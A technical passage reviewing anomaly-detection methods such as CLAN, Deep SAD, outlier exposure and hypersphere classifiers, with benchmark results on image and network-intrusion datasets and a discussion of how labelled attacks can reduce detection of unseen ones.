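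Adding more artificial anomalies doesn't correct a poor choice of reference. The theoretical error bound depends on the smaller of the two sample sizes, so adding random points beyond the number of benign connections helps little. In practice, using 30 times as many random points lowered the score for probing attacks from 0.937 to 0.733.

CLAN's partial resampling should produce harder examples than uniform noise, because an altered flow keeps some of its benign features. The resampling probability can be neither too low nor too high. With 20 features and $p=0.1$, two features change on average, but 12% of the altered flows are exact copies of benign ones, since $0.9^{20}=0.12$. CLAN mistakenly pushes these copies away from benign traffic. With $p=0.5$, exact copies practically disappear, but about ten features change at once, and few attacks are likely to resemble such flows.

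Steinwart and colleagues had anticipated the wider problem. Choosing a reference distribution and a threshold defines what counts as an anomaly. If the aim is to find intrusions, that choice is a guess about what intrusions look like, and a detector can perform almost perfectly against the reference but poorly against attackers. In their test on 16 months of traffic from one computer, they used uniform random points as anomalies. The result shows how well their method outlined normal traffic, but not how well it would detect attacks.

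CLAN would also pull any attacks hidden in the training data into the benign cluster. Wilkie and colleagues acknowledge this and leave testing it to later work. Ordinary contrastive training may be less affected, because it pushes all inputs apart. When Sohn and colleagues mixed anomalies into the training photographs, the anomalies improved the contrastive encoder, provided that the final detector was fitted to clean photographs. Fifty clean photographs could be enough.

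Wilkie and colleagues chose the resampling probability and range by trying 200 random settings for the model. They removed attacks from the training part of each trial but apparently not from the validation part, so known attacks probably influenced how the flows were altered. Only Heartbleed and SQL injection could not have influenced the choice, because all their samples were in the final test set. CLAN scored 0.998 on Heartbleed and 0.897 on SQL injection, its lowest result on any class.

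## Deep SAD and outlier exposure: adding examples of what is not normal

CLAN contrasts benign flows with randomly altered copies of them, which may look nothing like real attacks. Many developers have better examples to train on, such as a security team's records of past attacks or millions of downloadable photographs that don't show the object they want to check. Deep SAD and outlier exposure are methods for training on such examples with the aim of also catching other kinds of anomalies.

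### Why an ordinary classifier is a poor fit

Classifiers usually assume that similar inputs belong to the same class (the cluster assumption). *Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* argues that this holds for normal data but not for anomalies, which may have nothing in common except that they are not normal. For example, a port scan and data theft can each look more like benign traffic than like each other.

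Suppose benign flows have packets of 0.9 to 1.1 times the usual length, and the only labelled attack has packets of three times the usual length. A classifier can separate them with a boundary at twice the usual length. It would then label an unseen attack with packets a tenth of the usual length as benign, although no benign flow looks like it. Lau, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection*, give a medical example. If all the sick patients in the training data have high blood pressure, a classifier will treat a patient with very low blood pressure as healthy.

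The error comes from comparing two small densities. As with CLAN's altered flows, the ideal classifier accepts $x$ when a density ratio exceeds a threshold. Here the ratio is $q(x)/a(x)$, where $q$ is the density of normal data and $a$ is the density of the known anomalies. If $q(x)=0.01$ and $a(x)=0.0001$, the ratio is 100 and the classifier accepts $x$, even though normal data hardly ever occur there.

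### The Deep SAD objective

Deep SAD keeps the fixed centre $c$ of Deep SVDD and adds a term for labelled data. The training set has $n$ unlabelled inputs $x_i$, most of them normal, and $m$ labelled inputs $\tilde x_j$, with $\tilde y_j=+1$ for normal and $\tilde y_j=-1$ for anomalous. With $s(x)=\|\phi(x;W)-c\|^2$ for the squared distance from the centre, the objective is

$$\min_W\; \frac{1}{n+m}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{n}s(x_i)+\eta\sum_{j=1}^{m}s(\tilde x_j)^{\tilde y_j}\Big]+\text{a penalty on large weights}.$$

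The exponent leaves the squared distance unchanged for labelled normal inputs and inverts it for anomalies. An anomaly at distance 0.5 from the centre adds 4 to the sum, one at distance 1 adds 1, and one at distance 10 adds 0.01. The parameter $\eta$ sets the weight of the labelled data, and $\eta=1$ worked well in the experiments. Without labelled data, the objective matches Deep SVDD's.

Ruff and colleagues tried several other penalties, the simplest being minus the squared distance. This has no lower limit, so moving one anomaly from distance 10 to distance 100 would lower the sum by 9,900, enough to outweigh a worse fit to the normal data, and training diverged. A hinge loss, which penalises an anomaly only while it lies within a chosen margin of the centre, was hard to optimise and performed worse. A third group of losses needed scale parameters, which are hard to choose because the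 embedding changes during training. The inverse square is smooth, never falls below zero and needs no margin. CLAN uses a hinge loss successfully, perhaps because its cosine distances lie between 0 and 1, which makes a margin easier to set.

Labelled anomalies also discourage hypersphere collapse. A network that maps every input to $c$ has no loss on normal data, but each labelled anomaly then adds about a million to the sum. (The penalty would be infinite, but Ruff and colleagues add a millionth to the denominator.)

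In the earlier two-feature example, Deep SVDD gave the amount of outgoing data a weight of zero and missed the data theft at $(1,4)$. Suppose the theft is now labelled as an anomaly. If $w_2$ is the weight on outgoing data, the four benign flows add $4w_2^2$ to the sum and the theft adds about $1/(16w_2^2)$. The sum is lowest at $w_2^2=1/8$, which raises the theft's score from 0.0001 to 2.0, while the benign training flows score about 0.13 to 0.14.

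The detector would also catch an unseen attack that sends out unusually little data, such as a flow at $(1,-3)$, which scores 1.1. A classifier with a straight boundary between the benign flows and the theft would accept that flow. The harmless video call still raises a false alarm, with a score of 0.235. The benefit depends on which attack is labelled. If the labelled attack differs from benign traffic only in its long packets, the best value of $w_2$ is still zero, and the detector still misses the theft.

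### Low entropy for normal data, high entropy for anomalies

Ruff and colleagues also describe the method in terms of entropy. Normal embeddings should be concentrated, as in Deep SVDD, and anomalous ones spread out, because anomalies come from many different sources. With $Z^+$ for the normal embeddings and $Z^-$ for the anomalous ones, the aim is to maximise

$$I(X;Z)+\beta\,\big(H(Z^-)-H(Z^+)\big).$$

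The mutual information $I(X;Z)$ measures how much an embedding reveals about its input, and pre-training an autoencoder helps increase $I(X;Z)$. The constant $\beta$ weights the entropy difference.

The loss fits this aim better for normal data than for anomalies. Variance sets an upper limit on entropy, so pulling normal embeddings together limits their entropy. Pushing anomalies away from the centre raises that limit without necessarily raising the entropy itself. A network that sent every labelled anomaly to the same distant point would have a low loss, although those embeddings would not be spread out.

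### Anomaly classes held out of training

Ruff and colleagues tested Deep SAD on three image collections of ten classes each. In the first set of experiments, one class was normal and the labelled anomalies came from one other class. The test used all nine remaining classes as anomalies, so eight of them were unseen. The table gives the mean AUROC over the 90 combinations of normal and known anomalous class.

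| Labelled share of training data | CIFAR-10: Deep SAD | CIFAR-10: classifier | Fashion-MNIST: Deep SAD | Fashion-MNIST: classifier | MNIST: Deep SAD | MNIST: classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (Deep SVDD) | 0.609 | – | 0.892 | – | 0.928 | – |
| 1% | 0.726 | 0.556 | 0.900 | 0.744 | 0.964 | 0.928 |
| 5% | 0.779 | 0.635 | 0.905 | 0.768 | 0.967 | 0.945 |
| 10% | 0.798 | 0.677 | 0.913 | 0.790 | 0.969 | 0.950 |
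| 20% | 0.819 | 0.805 | 0.910 | 0.814 | 0.969 | 0.956 |

On CIFAR-10, 1% is only about 50 photographs. These scores include the known class, but it makes up just a ninth of the test anomalies and can't account for the whole gain. Even if Deep SAD had separated that class perfectly, its mean AUROC on the eight unseen classes would have been at least

$$\frac{9\times 0.726-1}{8}=0.69,$$

compared with 0.609 for Deep SVDD. By the same calculation, the classifier's mean on unseen classes could have been as low as 0.50, which is chance.

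Training on more varied anomalies also helped. In another test, 5% of the training data had labels and 10% of the unlabelled data were anomalies. Going from one known anomaly class to five raised Deep SAD's AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 0.718 to 0.804, while the classifier stayed at about 0.61. On MNIST, the classifier rose from 0.836 to 0.969 and nearly matched Deep SAD.

The evidence for Deep SAD is weaker on Fashion-MNIST. A one-class SVM trained without labelled anomalies scored 0.928, higher than Deep SAD scored with any share of labels, although Ruff and colleagues had tuned the SVM on some of the test images.

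### Outlier exposure

Deep SAD needs someone to label anomalies. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, used large public datasets instead. Outlier exposure trains a detector on auxiliary data that are not normal and do not overlap with the anomalies in the test. If $L$ is the detector's original loss and $L_{\text{OE}}$ a loss on the auxiliary data, the objective is

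$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{normal}}[L(x)]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim\text{outliers}}[L_{\text{OE}}(x')].$$

In the main experiments, the detector is a classifier that sorts normal images into $k$ known classes and assigns a probability $f_c(x)$ to each class $c$. It treats an image as anomalous if its highest class probability is low. The extra loss makes the classifier less confident on outliers:

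$$L_{\text{OE}}(x')=-\frac1k\sum_{c=1}^{k}\ln f_c(x').$$

With ten classes, a probability of 0.91 for one class and 0.01 for each of the others gives a loss of 4.15. Equal probabilities give 2.30, the lowest possible value.

The table shows FPR@95 averaged over several kinds of unseen anomaly. The outliers were web photographs, with images from the normal dataset removed.

| Normal data | Without outliers | With outliers |
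|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 6.3% | 0.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 34.9% | 9.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.7% | 38.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 66.3% | 14.0% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 63.5% | 28.2% |

The outliers do not have to resemble the anomalies closely. The house-number detector was trained with photographs of natural scenes as outliers, yet its FPR@95 on a collection of icons fell from 11.4% to 0.3%.

The choice of outliers still matters. Hendrycks and colleagues tried adding noise to normal images, but the network memorised the noise pattern and became no better at detecting new anomalies. Artificial images from a generative network raised FPR@95 on CIFAR-10 from 32.3% to 37.3%, while real photographs lowered it to 11.8%. More varied outliers also worked better. The area under the precision–recall curve for CIFAR-10 was 0.785 when the outliers came from ten classes of photograph, 0.851 with 30 classes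 and 0.853 with 50. The number of photographs mattered less. Many of the experiments used about 1% of a collection of 80 million, and using only 50,000 photographs hardly reduced performance.

Outlier exposure can also correct a detector trained without class labels. A density model trained on CIFAR-10 photographs gave images of house numbers a higher density than the photographs, so its AUROC was only 0.158. Hendrycks and colleagues then trained it to give outliers a lower density than normal images, by at least a fixed margin, and the AUROC rose to 0.758.

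### The hypersphere classifier

Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection*, derived a close relative of Deep SAD from the loss of an ordinary classifier. Let $z=\phi(x)$ be an embedding and $\ell(z)$ the estimated probability that the input is normal. With $y=1$ for normal inputs and $y=0$ for anomalies, the cross-entropy loss for one input is

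$$-y\ln \ell(z)-(1-y)\ln\big(1-\ell(z)\big).$$

An ordinary classifier uses $\ell(z)=1/(1+e^{-(w\cdot z+b)})$, where $w$ and $b$ are learned. This exceeds one half when $w\cdot z+b>0$, so the classifier accepts everything on one side of a plane, which is called a half-space. The hypersphere classifier uses a radial function, one that depends only on distance from the origin:

$$\ell(z)=e^{-\|z\|^2}.$$

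Substituting this into the cross-entropy gives

$$y\,\|z\|^2-(1-y)\ln\big(1-e^{-\|z\|^2}\big).$$

For normal inputs, this is the Deep SVDD distance loss with its centre at the origin. For anomalies, the loss is large near the origin and falls towards zero with distance. The probability of being normal exceeds one half when $\|z\|^2<\ln 2\approx 0.69$, so the classifier accepts points inside a ball around the origin.

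Ruff and colleagues report that the hypersphere classifier performs better than Deep SAD, but the improvement seems to come from the distance function rather than the derivation. With the squared distance, the classifier scored 0.945 on CIFAR-10, the same as Deep SAD. Replacing $\|z\|^2$ with $\sqrt{\|z\|^2+1}-1$, which grows more slowly at large distances, raised the score to about 0.96.

### Closed regions and half-spaces

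The unseen attack with very short packets passes the classifier because a half-space extends without limit, while a ball has a boundary in every direction. Lau, Seck and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Non-separable Binary Classification and its Applications in Anomaly Detection*, measured this difference by counting how many shapes of one type must overlap to enclose a bounded region. In $n$ dimensions, one ball is enough, while half-spaces require at least $n+1$. In two dimensions, for example, three half-planes can enclose a triangle. They proposed a compromise that accepts a layer on both sides of a plane and rejects everything farther away. Enclosing a region takes $n$ such layers.

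However, a ball in the embedding can correspond to an unbounded region of inputs. When Deep SVDD gives outgoing data a weight of zero, its ball corresponds to an endless strip of flows with packets of about the usual length and any amount of outgoing data. A deep network can also map inputs so that a half-space in the embedding corresponds to a bounded region of inputs. The shape of the last layer's region therefore makes some errors more likely, but does not determine how the whole detector behaves.

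### When 64 photographs were enough

On photographs, the choice between a ball and a half-space made little difference. Ruff and colleagues treated one class as normal and the rest as anomalies, and drew outliers from web collections that excluded the test classes. *Exposing Outlier Exposure* (Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues, 2022) extended the comparison, and the table combines mean AUROCs from both papers. The GT+ method learns to recognise how an image has been transformed, for example by rotation.

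| Method | Uses outliers | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, 30 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep SVDD | no | 0.648 | 0.611 |
| GT+ | no | 0.901 | 0.848 |
| GT+ | yes | 0.956 | 0.857 |
| Deep SAD | yes | 0.945 | 0.967 |
| Hypersphere classifier | yes | 0.959 | 0.973 |
| Ordinary classifier | yes | 0.961 | 0.977 |

The ordinary classifier came first on both datasets. On ImageNet, it needed only 64 random outlier images to beat the earlier methods in Ruff and colleagues' comparison, the best of which scored 0.857. It needed about 256 to beat CSI, the contrastive method with shifted copies, which Liznerski and colleagues added to the comparison and which scored 0.916 without outliers. Even one class of outlier could be enough. A network trained to tell cars from beavers was competitive at detecting everything that is not a car, although the test contained no beavers.

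The closed region helped when outliers were very scarce. The hypersphere classifier did better than the ordinary classifier until there were about 8 outliers on CIFAR-10 or about 32 on ImageNet. Liznerski and colleagues also searched for the best and worst single outlier. On ten ImageNet classes, the best one gave the hypersphere classifier an AUROC of 0.793 and the ordinary classifier 0.755. With the worst one, the ordinary classifier scored 0.263, far below chance. The search used test scores, so it shows how much the choice can matter, but a developer couldn't use it to pick an outlier.

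### Blurred outliers and handwritten digits

According to Ruff and colleagues, training with a few outliers works well because photographs contain information at several scales, from the overall layout to the fine texture of fur or metal. One outlier may therefore provide many examples of what normal images do not look like.

They tested this by blurring the 64 ImageNet outliers, which removes the fine detail first. Even slight blurring sharply lowered the AUROC of both classifiers, and with enough blurring the hypersphere classifier did better than the ordinary one. Results on CIFAR-10 were similar. However, they blurred only the outliers. A network could then separate normal training images from outliers by sharpness alone, which wouldn't help in the test because the anomalies there are sharp. Hendrycks and colleagues' network had learned a similar shortcut from noise. The fall in AUROC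 fits the multiscale explanation, but the shortcut could also produce it. Blurring the normal images as well would help distinguish the two explanations.

MNIST provides separate evidence. Its small images of handwritten digits have little fine structure, and the outliers were handwritten letters. The hypersphere classifier did better than the ordinary one at every level of blurring, and whether the letters came from one class or many. It still performed well after heavy blurring. Liznerski and colleagues also found that it performed well with a single outlier, while the ordinary classifier needed many. With the full set of letters, the hypersphere classifier scored 0.982 and the ordinary one scored 0.984.

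The choice of benchmark may also explain part of the success on photographs. Steinwart and colleagues had shown that a reference distribution amounts to a guess about what anomalies look like. Random web photographs are a very good guess for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, because the anomalies there are photographs of something other than the normal class, as are nearly all random photographs from the web.

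Random photographs are a poor guess at what defects in manufactured goods look like. MVTec-AD contains photographs of products such as screws, bottles and carpet, and its anomalies are scratches, cracks and similar faults. With random photographs as outliers, the hypersphere classifier scored about 0.70 and the ordinary classifier 0.66, while a specialised method scored about 0.99. Adding more random photographs hardly helped.

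### Image anomaly detection in 2026

The CIFAR-10 and ImageNet scores are now mainly of historical interest. By 2022, Liznerski and colleagues had reached 0.985 on CIFAR-10 and 0.999 on ImageNet without any training images from either benchmark. They used CLIP, a network trained on 400 million image-text pairs, to compare each photograph with two phrases, "a photo of a [normal class]" and "a photo of something". They warned that CLIP's training data may have included the kinds of object used as anomalies in the test.

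Research has largely moved to industrial defects, where training on normal images alone is still common. *SwinAD* (2026) describes this as the standard setup for MVTec-AD and also tests on two newer datasets. One, Real-IAD, has 99,721 normal and 51,329 anomalous images, and *MambaADv2* (2026) calls it the largest industrial benchmark to date.

High scores on MVTec-AD depend partly on its controlled photographs. *Visual Prompting Meets Feature Reconstruction-Based Anomaly Detection with Dual-Teacher Supervision* (2026) describes a version with random textures as backgrounds. The performance of popular methods fell by 1.7 to 16 percentage points, and their ranking sometimes changed. A new background is not a defect, so the drop resembles the problem of unfamiliar benign traffic. A successor benchmark, MVTec AD 2, includes transparent objects, overlapping objects and defect-free products that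 vary a great deal. According to *SuperAD* (2025), mainstream methods score below 30% on its hardest categories, such as cans and rice.

### Would a few outliers be enough for network traffic?

There are good reasons to doubt that the 64-image result carries over to network flows. A flow is a short list of summary numbers without a photograph's layers of detail, so it is closer to the MNIST case. Random photographs also have no obvious counterpart among flows, because a random flow from the internet is probably benign and a recorded attack belongs to a particular class. Finally, benign traffic is varied, and when Liznerski and colleagues made the normal data more varied by treating all but one of the image classes as normal, both classifiers needed more outliers to perform well.

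Experiments on NSL-KDD, the older intrusion benchmark, support these doubts. In 2025, Lau and colleagues trained detectors on normal traffic and one known attack class, privilege escalation, in which an intruder gains more rights on a computer. They also trained the ordinary classifier with uniformly random points as additional anomalies. The table gives the area under the precision–recall curve.

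| Attack class | Chance | Classifier | Classifier with random points | Deep SAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service (unseen) | 0.431 | 0.345 | 0.793 | 0.899 |
| Probing (unseen) | 0.197 | 0.180 | 0.649 | 0.871 |
| Remote access (unseen) | 0.218 | 0.543 | 0.609 | 0.391 |
| Privilege escalation (known) | 0.007 | 0.609 | 0.486 | 0.058 |

The ordinary classifier fell below chance on two of the three unseen classes. Adding only one random point for every thousand real training examples largely corrected this, and the classifier then scored 0.744 on denial of service and 0.651 on probing.

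The density ratio explains why random points help. If these points make up half the anomalies and have density 1 everywhere, the combined anomaly density never falls below 0.5. At the point where $q(x)=0.01$, the ratio drops from 100 to about 0.02, and the classifier rejects the input. The random points bound the accepted region without any change to the last layer. Noise was useless as outliers for photographs, but here it helped detect unseen attacks more than the real attacks alone did.

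Deep SAD without random points did best on denial of service and probing, as one would expect if a compact model suits this kind of data. But it did worse than the plain classifier on remote access and far worse on the known class. Adding random points to Deep SAD lowered its scores on three of the four classes.

Other tests on tabular data also give mixed support. On six small datasets, mostly medical measurements and satellite data, Deep SAD with 1% labelled anomalies always scored higher than Deep SVDD. However, a one-class SVM without labelled anomalies scored higher than Deep SAD on four of the six, again with some tuning on test data. *Latent Outlier Exposure for Anomaly Detection with Contaminated Data* (2022) reports that even unlabelled anomalies can help if the method correctly identifies them in the training data. Its tests covered 30 tabular datasets, including intrusion data.

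A closed region does not guarantee success either. In an earlier test on NSL-KDD, with denial of service as the known attack, Lau and colleagues compared networks with different output regions. The network built from radial functions scored 0.406 over all attacks, below the 0.569 expected by chance, while an ordinary network scored 0.877. Their compromise, which accepts a layer around a plane, scored 0.941. The radial network did badly even on the known attack, so it probably failed to train.

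A one-class SVM fitted without labelled attacks detected unseen attacks better than any neural network in that test. It scored 0.827 on probing, 0.405 on privilege escalation and 0.760 on remote access, compared with 0.795, 0.100 and 0.510 for the best network on each. The networks had a clear advantage only on denial of service, the attack they had trained on, where the best network scored 0.974 and the SVM scored 0.779.

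## When known anomalies make a detector worse at finding new ones

The SVM's better results on unseen attacks don't prove that the labelled attack harmed the networks, because an SVM and a neural network differ in many other ways. Ye, Chen and Zheng (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection*, compared more similar detectors. They trained some on normal data alone and related versions on the same data plus one class of labelled anomaly, then tested both on every other anomaly class. The labels greatly raised recall on some unseen classes and cut it by more than half on others.

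### Relative scoring bias

Ye and colleagues measure the effect of the labels by the difference in recall between two detectors with the same false positive rate, which they call the relative scoring bias. Let $s$ be the anomaly score of the benign-only detector and $s'$ that of the version with labels. Each has its own threshold, $t$ or $t'$, set so that the same share of normal inputs raises an alarm. Then

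$$\xi = P(s'(x)>t' \mid x \text{ is an anomaly}) - P(s(x)>t \mid x \text{ is an anomaly}).$$

A positive $\xi$ means that the labels helped. The value depends on which anomalies $x$ stands for, so $\xi$ can be positive for one class and negative for another, even with the same pair of detectors.

If all the scores follow Gaussian distributions, $\xi$ has a simple formula. Let normal scores have mean $\mu_0$ and standard deviation $\sigma_0$, let anomaly scores have $\mu_a$ and $\sigma_a$, and let primes mark the detector with labels. With $\Phi$ for the cumulative distribution of a standard Gaussian,

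$$\xi=\Phi\!\left(\frac{z\sigma_0+\mu_0-\mu_a}{\sigma_a}\right)-\Phi\!\left(\frac{z\sigma_0'+\mu_0'-\mu_a'}{\sigma_a'}\right),$$

where $z$ is 1.645 for a false positive rate of 5%. The table works through an invented example, giving each set of scores as a mean and a standard deviation.

| | Benign-only | With labels |
|---|---|---|
| Normal scores | 10 ± 2 | 10 ± 4 |
| Threshold | 13.3 | 16.6 |
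| Labelled class: scores | 12 ± 3 | 26 ± 3 |
| Labelled class: recall | 33% | 99.9% |
| Unseen class: scores | 16 ± 3 | 16 ± 3 |
| Unseen class: recall | 82% | 42% |

So $\xi$ is +0.67 for the labelled class and −0.39 for the unseen one, although the scores of the unseen class have not changed. The second detector misses more of the unseen anomalies because its scores for normal data are more spread out, which raises the threshold.

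Estimating $\xi$ takes labelled anomalies, which are rare. Ye and colleagues proved that a large enough random sample gives an estimate within $\varepsilon$ of the true value with probability at least $1-\delta$. If a share $\alpha$ of the sample is anomalous, the main term in the required sample size is

$$\frac{8}{\varepsilon^2}\left(\frac{2-\alpha}{\alpha}\right)^2\ln\frac{2}{1-\sqrt{1-\delta}}.$$

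For an error of at most 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, this comes to 1.1 million inputs when 20% of them are anomalies and 554 million when 1% are.

The proof shows that such samples are sufficient, but much smaller ones may be enough. On any one anomaly, the difference between the two detectors' outputs is −1, 0 or 1, so its standard deviation is at most 1. If the thresholds are accurate, the average over $k$ anomalies then has a 95% margin of error of at most about $1.96/\sqrt{k}$. A margin of 5 points requires about 1,540 anomalies. The million-flow network has 100 attacks a day, so collecting that many would take about 15 days, and someone would have to label them all. The anomalies would also have to come from the class in question, so even a large sample of port scans could not be used to measure the effect on an attack that nobody has recorded yet.

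### One labelled class at a time

The study covered six detectors. It trained Deep SVDD and an ordinary autoencoder, which scores an input by its reconstruction error, on normal data alone. Deep SAD and the hypersphere classifier served as versions of Deep SVDD that also train on labelled anomalies. The last two were modified autoencoders that learned to reconstruct the labelled anomalies badly.

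Ye and colleagues used small images of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), satellite images of soil, and recordings of mobile-phone radio spectrum. In each dataset, they chose one class as normal and another as the labelled anomaly, which had a tenth as many training examples, and tested each remaining class separately. They set every threshold to allow 5% false positives.

The spectrum data come closest to intrusion detection. They contain normal use and four kinds of misuse, two with narrowband signals and two with wideband signals. The table shows recall for Deep SVDD and for Deep SAD with two choices of labelled class.

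| Misuse class | Deep SVDD | Deep SAD, narrowband 10 ms labelled | Deep SAD, clear wideband labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowband, 10 ms | 0.03 | 0.99 | 0.06 |
| Narrowband, 5 ms | 0.02 | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| Wideband, blocked path | 0.99 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| Wideband, clear path | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

With labels for one narrowband attack, the detector learned to catch both narrowband attacks, but it then missed at least half of the wideband attacks, which Deep SVDD had caught almost without fail. Average recall over the four classes still rose from 0.51 to 0.70, so a team that looked only at that average would have missed the drop on wideband attacks. Average recall over the three unseen classes fell from 0.67 to 0.60. The other three detectors trained with labels also lost between 35 and 56 percentage points of recall on each wideband class.

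Labels for a wideband attack did no harm but helped little, because Deep SVDD already detected both wideband classes and recall on the narrowband classes stayed at 6% or less.

### Near and distant anomalies

In the raw data, the 10 ms narrowband attack is close to normal use, at a Euclidean distance of 6, while the clear wideband attack is at 44. Ye and colleagues found much the same pattern in the other datasets. Labelled anomalies close to normal data help a detector find similar anomalies but can reduce its recall on the rest, while distant ones seldom reduce it.

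Tops were the normal class, shirts the near anomaly class, and sneakers the distant one. Labelling shirts raised Deep SAD's recall on coats from 0.14 to 0.92, but lowered it on boots from 0.92 to 0.29 and on sneakers from 0.55 to 0.12. Labelling sneakers raised recall on sandals from 0.30 to 0.99 and on bags from 0.49 to 0.80, and lowered it by no more than 0.01 on any class. Labelling a distant class can still reduce recall, however. When the hypersphere classifier was trained on the same sneakers, its recall on trousers fell from 0.32 to 0.11.

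Ye and colleagues suggest that near anomalies change the scoring function more. The earlier two-feature example shows one way this could cause harm. Deep SVDD ignored outgoing data and gave the four benign flows scores of at most 0.012. Suppose a labelled attack at $(1,\,1.5)$ sends out slightly more data than any benign flow. To move this attack away from the centre, Deep SAD has to give outgoing data a squared weight of about 1/3. The attack's score rises to 0.75, but the benign scores also rise, to about 0.35, because the benign flows vary in the same feature.

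An unseen attack at $(1.4,\,0)$, with longer packets and an average amount of outgoing data, scores about 0.15 before the change and 0.14 after it, and only the first detector catches it. If the labelled attack is at $(3,\,0)$ instead, its packet length already puts it far from the benign data. Deep SAD's penalty shrinks with distance, so this attack changes the encoder much less. Outgoing data keeps a weight of zero, the highest benign score is about 0.03, and the detector still catches the unseen attack.

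The evidence for the rule is thin because it comes from only one near and one distant class in each of three datasets. Deep SVDD missed most anomalies in the near classes, with recalls of 0.03, 0.09 and 0.12, compared with 0.55 to 0.99 for the distant classes. Developers therefore have the most reason to label the anomalies that are most likely to make the detector worse at finding new ones.

Training on a mixture of near and distant anomalies removed most of the harm. When sneakers made up 10% of the labelled anomalies and shirts the other 90%, Deep SAD's recall on boots was 0.87, compared with 0.29 when it trained with shirts alone. However, all four detectors with labels lost recall on trousers in all three mixtures. Deep SVDD caught 32% of trousers, while Deep SAD caught 5% with an equal mixture, 6% with mostly shirts and 10% with mostly sneakers.

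Ye and colleagues attribute the drop in detection of trousers to their looking unlike both labelled classes. The distances they measured between raw images only partly support this. Trousers are 0.06 from shirts, while boots are 0.07 from sneakers and farther from shirts, yet detection of boots hardly suffered. Such distances seem to be at best a rough guide to which new anomalies a detector will get worse at finding.

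### A classifier that learned a colour

The detectors above all came from methods that model normal data, but an ordinary classifier can also go wrong by relying on a feature that its training anomalies happen to share. Liznerski, Varshneya and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Reimagining Anomalies* with handwritten digits in seven colours. Red digits were normal, and so was the digit one in any colour. They trained a classifier to separate these from blue anomalies only and tested it on anomalies of every colour. Its AUROC was 0.75, while the same kind of classifier trained with coloured letters as outliers scored 0.98.

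Liznerski and colleagues used counterfactual explanations to see what each classifier had learned. A second network changes an anomalous image as little as possible until the detector scores it as normal. For the classifier trained with letters, the second network correctly turned anomalies red or into ones. For the classifier trained on blue anomalies, this roughly worked for a blue zero but not for a cyan five or a yellow eight. They concluded that this classifier had learned to treat blue as the sign of an anomaly.

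The experiment shows that a narrow set of anomalies is much worse than a varied one. It is less clear whether a narrow set is worse than none. Deep SVDD averaged 0.77 over the paper's coloured-digit tests, about the same as the classifier's 0.75. Liznerski and colleagues recommend methods designed for anomaly detection because they consider them less prone to this bias, but they did not train one on the blue anomalies alone. Ye and colleagues' results suggest that such methods can have a similar problem.

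### Later tests, including network attacks

More recent studies with different designs also find that the value of labels depends heavily on the classes involved. Rasyidi, Alhussein and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Quantum-Classical Autoencoders for Unsupervised Network Intrusion Detection*, included a comparison with no quantum component. They turned the encoder of an autoencoder into a classifier, left one attack class at a time out of its training, and tested it on that class. The table gives the mean AUROC and its standard deviation.

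| Dataset | Classifier trained on the other attacks | Benign-only autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| UNSW-NB15 | 0.935 ± 0.067 | 0.833 ± 0.165 |
| NSL-KDD | 0.760 ± 0.271 | 0.945 ± 0.047 |
| CIC-IDS2017 | 0.850 ± 0.194 | 0.846 ± 0.138 |

Labels helped on one dataset, hurt on another and made no real difference on the third.

In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, Zaro (2026) ran a stricter test on a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017, with a false positive rate of 1%. Random forest and XGBoost are classifiers that combine many decision trees. An isolation forest is a benign-only method that scores an input by how few random splits it takes to separate it from the rest of the data. The table gives recall on each attack family when the classifiers had trained on the other five.

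| Unseen family | Random forest | XGBoost | Convolutional network | Isolation forest | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | 98.8% | 97.9% | 4.3% | 0.3% | 4.7% |
| Distributed flood (DDoS) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Port scan | 48.1% | 9.7% | 5.8% | 61.0% | 17.9% |
| Password guessing | 57.3% | 4.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Botnet | 94.0% | 20.6% | 28.5% | 1.7% | 4.5% |
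| Web attacks | 58.8% | 8.7% | 16.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| **Mean** | **76.2%** | **40.2%** | **25.8%** | **10.5%** | **4.6%** |

On average, the classifiers did far better than the benign-only detectors. They were trained on five families of attack, a more varied set than the single class in Ye and colleagues' main tests, which may explain part of their advantage. The exception was port scans, which the isolation forest caught more often than any classifier did. Because the classifiers and the benign-only detectors are different kinds of model, we can't tell from this comparison how much of each difference comes from the labels.

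How well the convolutional network detected a similar attack depended on which of the two it was trained on. It caught every distributed flood after training on denial-of-service attacks, but missed 96% of denial-of-service attacks after training on distributed floods.

Labels from a single class gave much smaller gains in Zhou, Wang and colleagues' *IMPACT* (2026), which tested detectors on time series with ten labelled anomalies. Deep SAD had a higher mean AUROC than the best of seven benign-only detectors on three of four datasets, but by no more than 0.02. On the fourth, which contained heart recordings, it scored 0.555, against 0.632 for the best benign-only detector. On recordings of epileptic seizures, whether Deep SAD came out ahead depended only on which type of seizure was labelled. It scored 0.750 with labels for one type and 0.536 with labels for another, against 0.663 for the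 best benign-only detector.

### Checks before adding attack labels

A security team can't measure the effect on attacks it has never seen, but it can run the same experiment on known attacks. It would leave out one class at a time, train the detector on the others, and compare its recall on the missing class with that of a detector trained only on benign data. The team needs a separate result for each class, because average recall can rise while recall on one class collapses. Small classes will give only a rough answer. Zaro had 32 web attacks per test, and by the calculation above, a difference in recall measured on so few could be off by 35 percentage points.

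The team should compare recall as well as AUROC, using a threshold set by how many alarms its analysts can handle. In Zaro's test, XGBoost had an AUROC of 0.949 on unseen port scans but caught only 10% of them.

A single training run is also not enough to show how well a detector finds new attacks. The random forest caught more than 80% of unseen port scans in two of Zaro's five runs and less than 26% in the other three, even though the runs differed only in random choices, such as which flows went into the training data.

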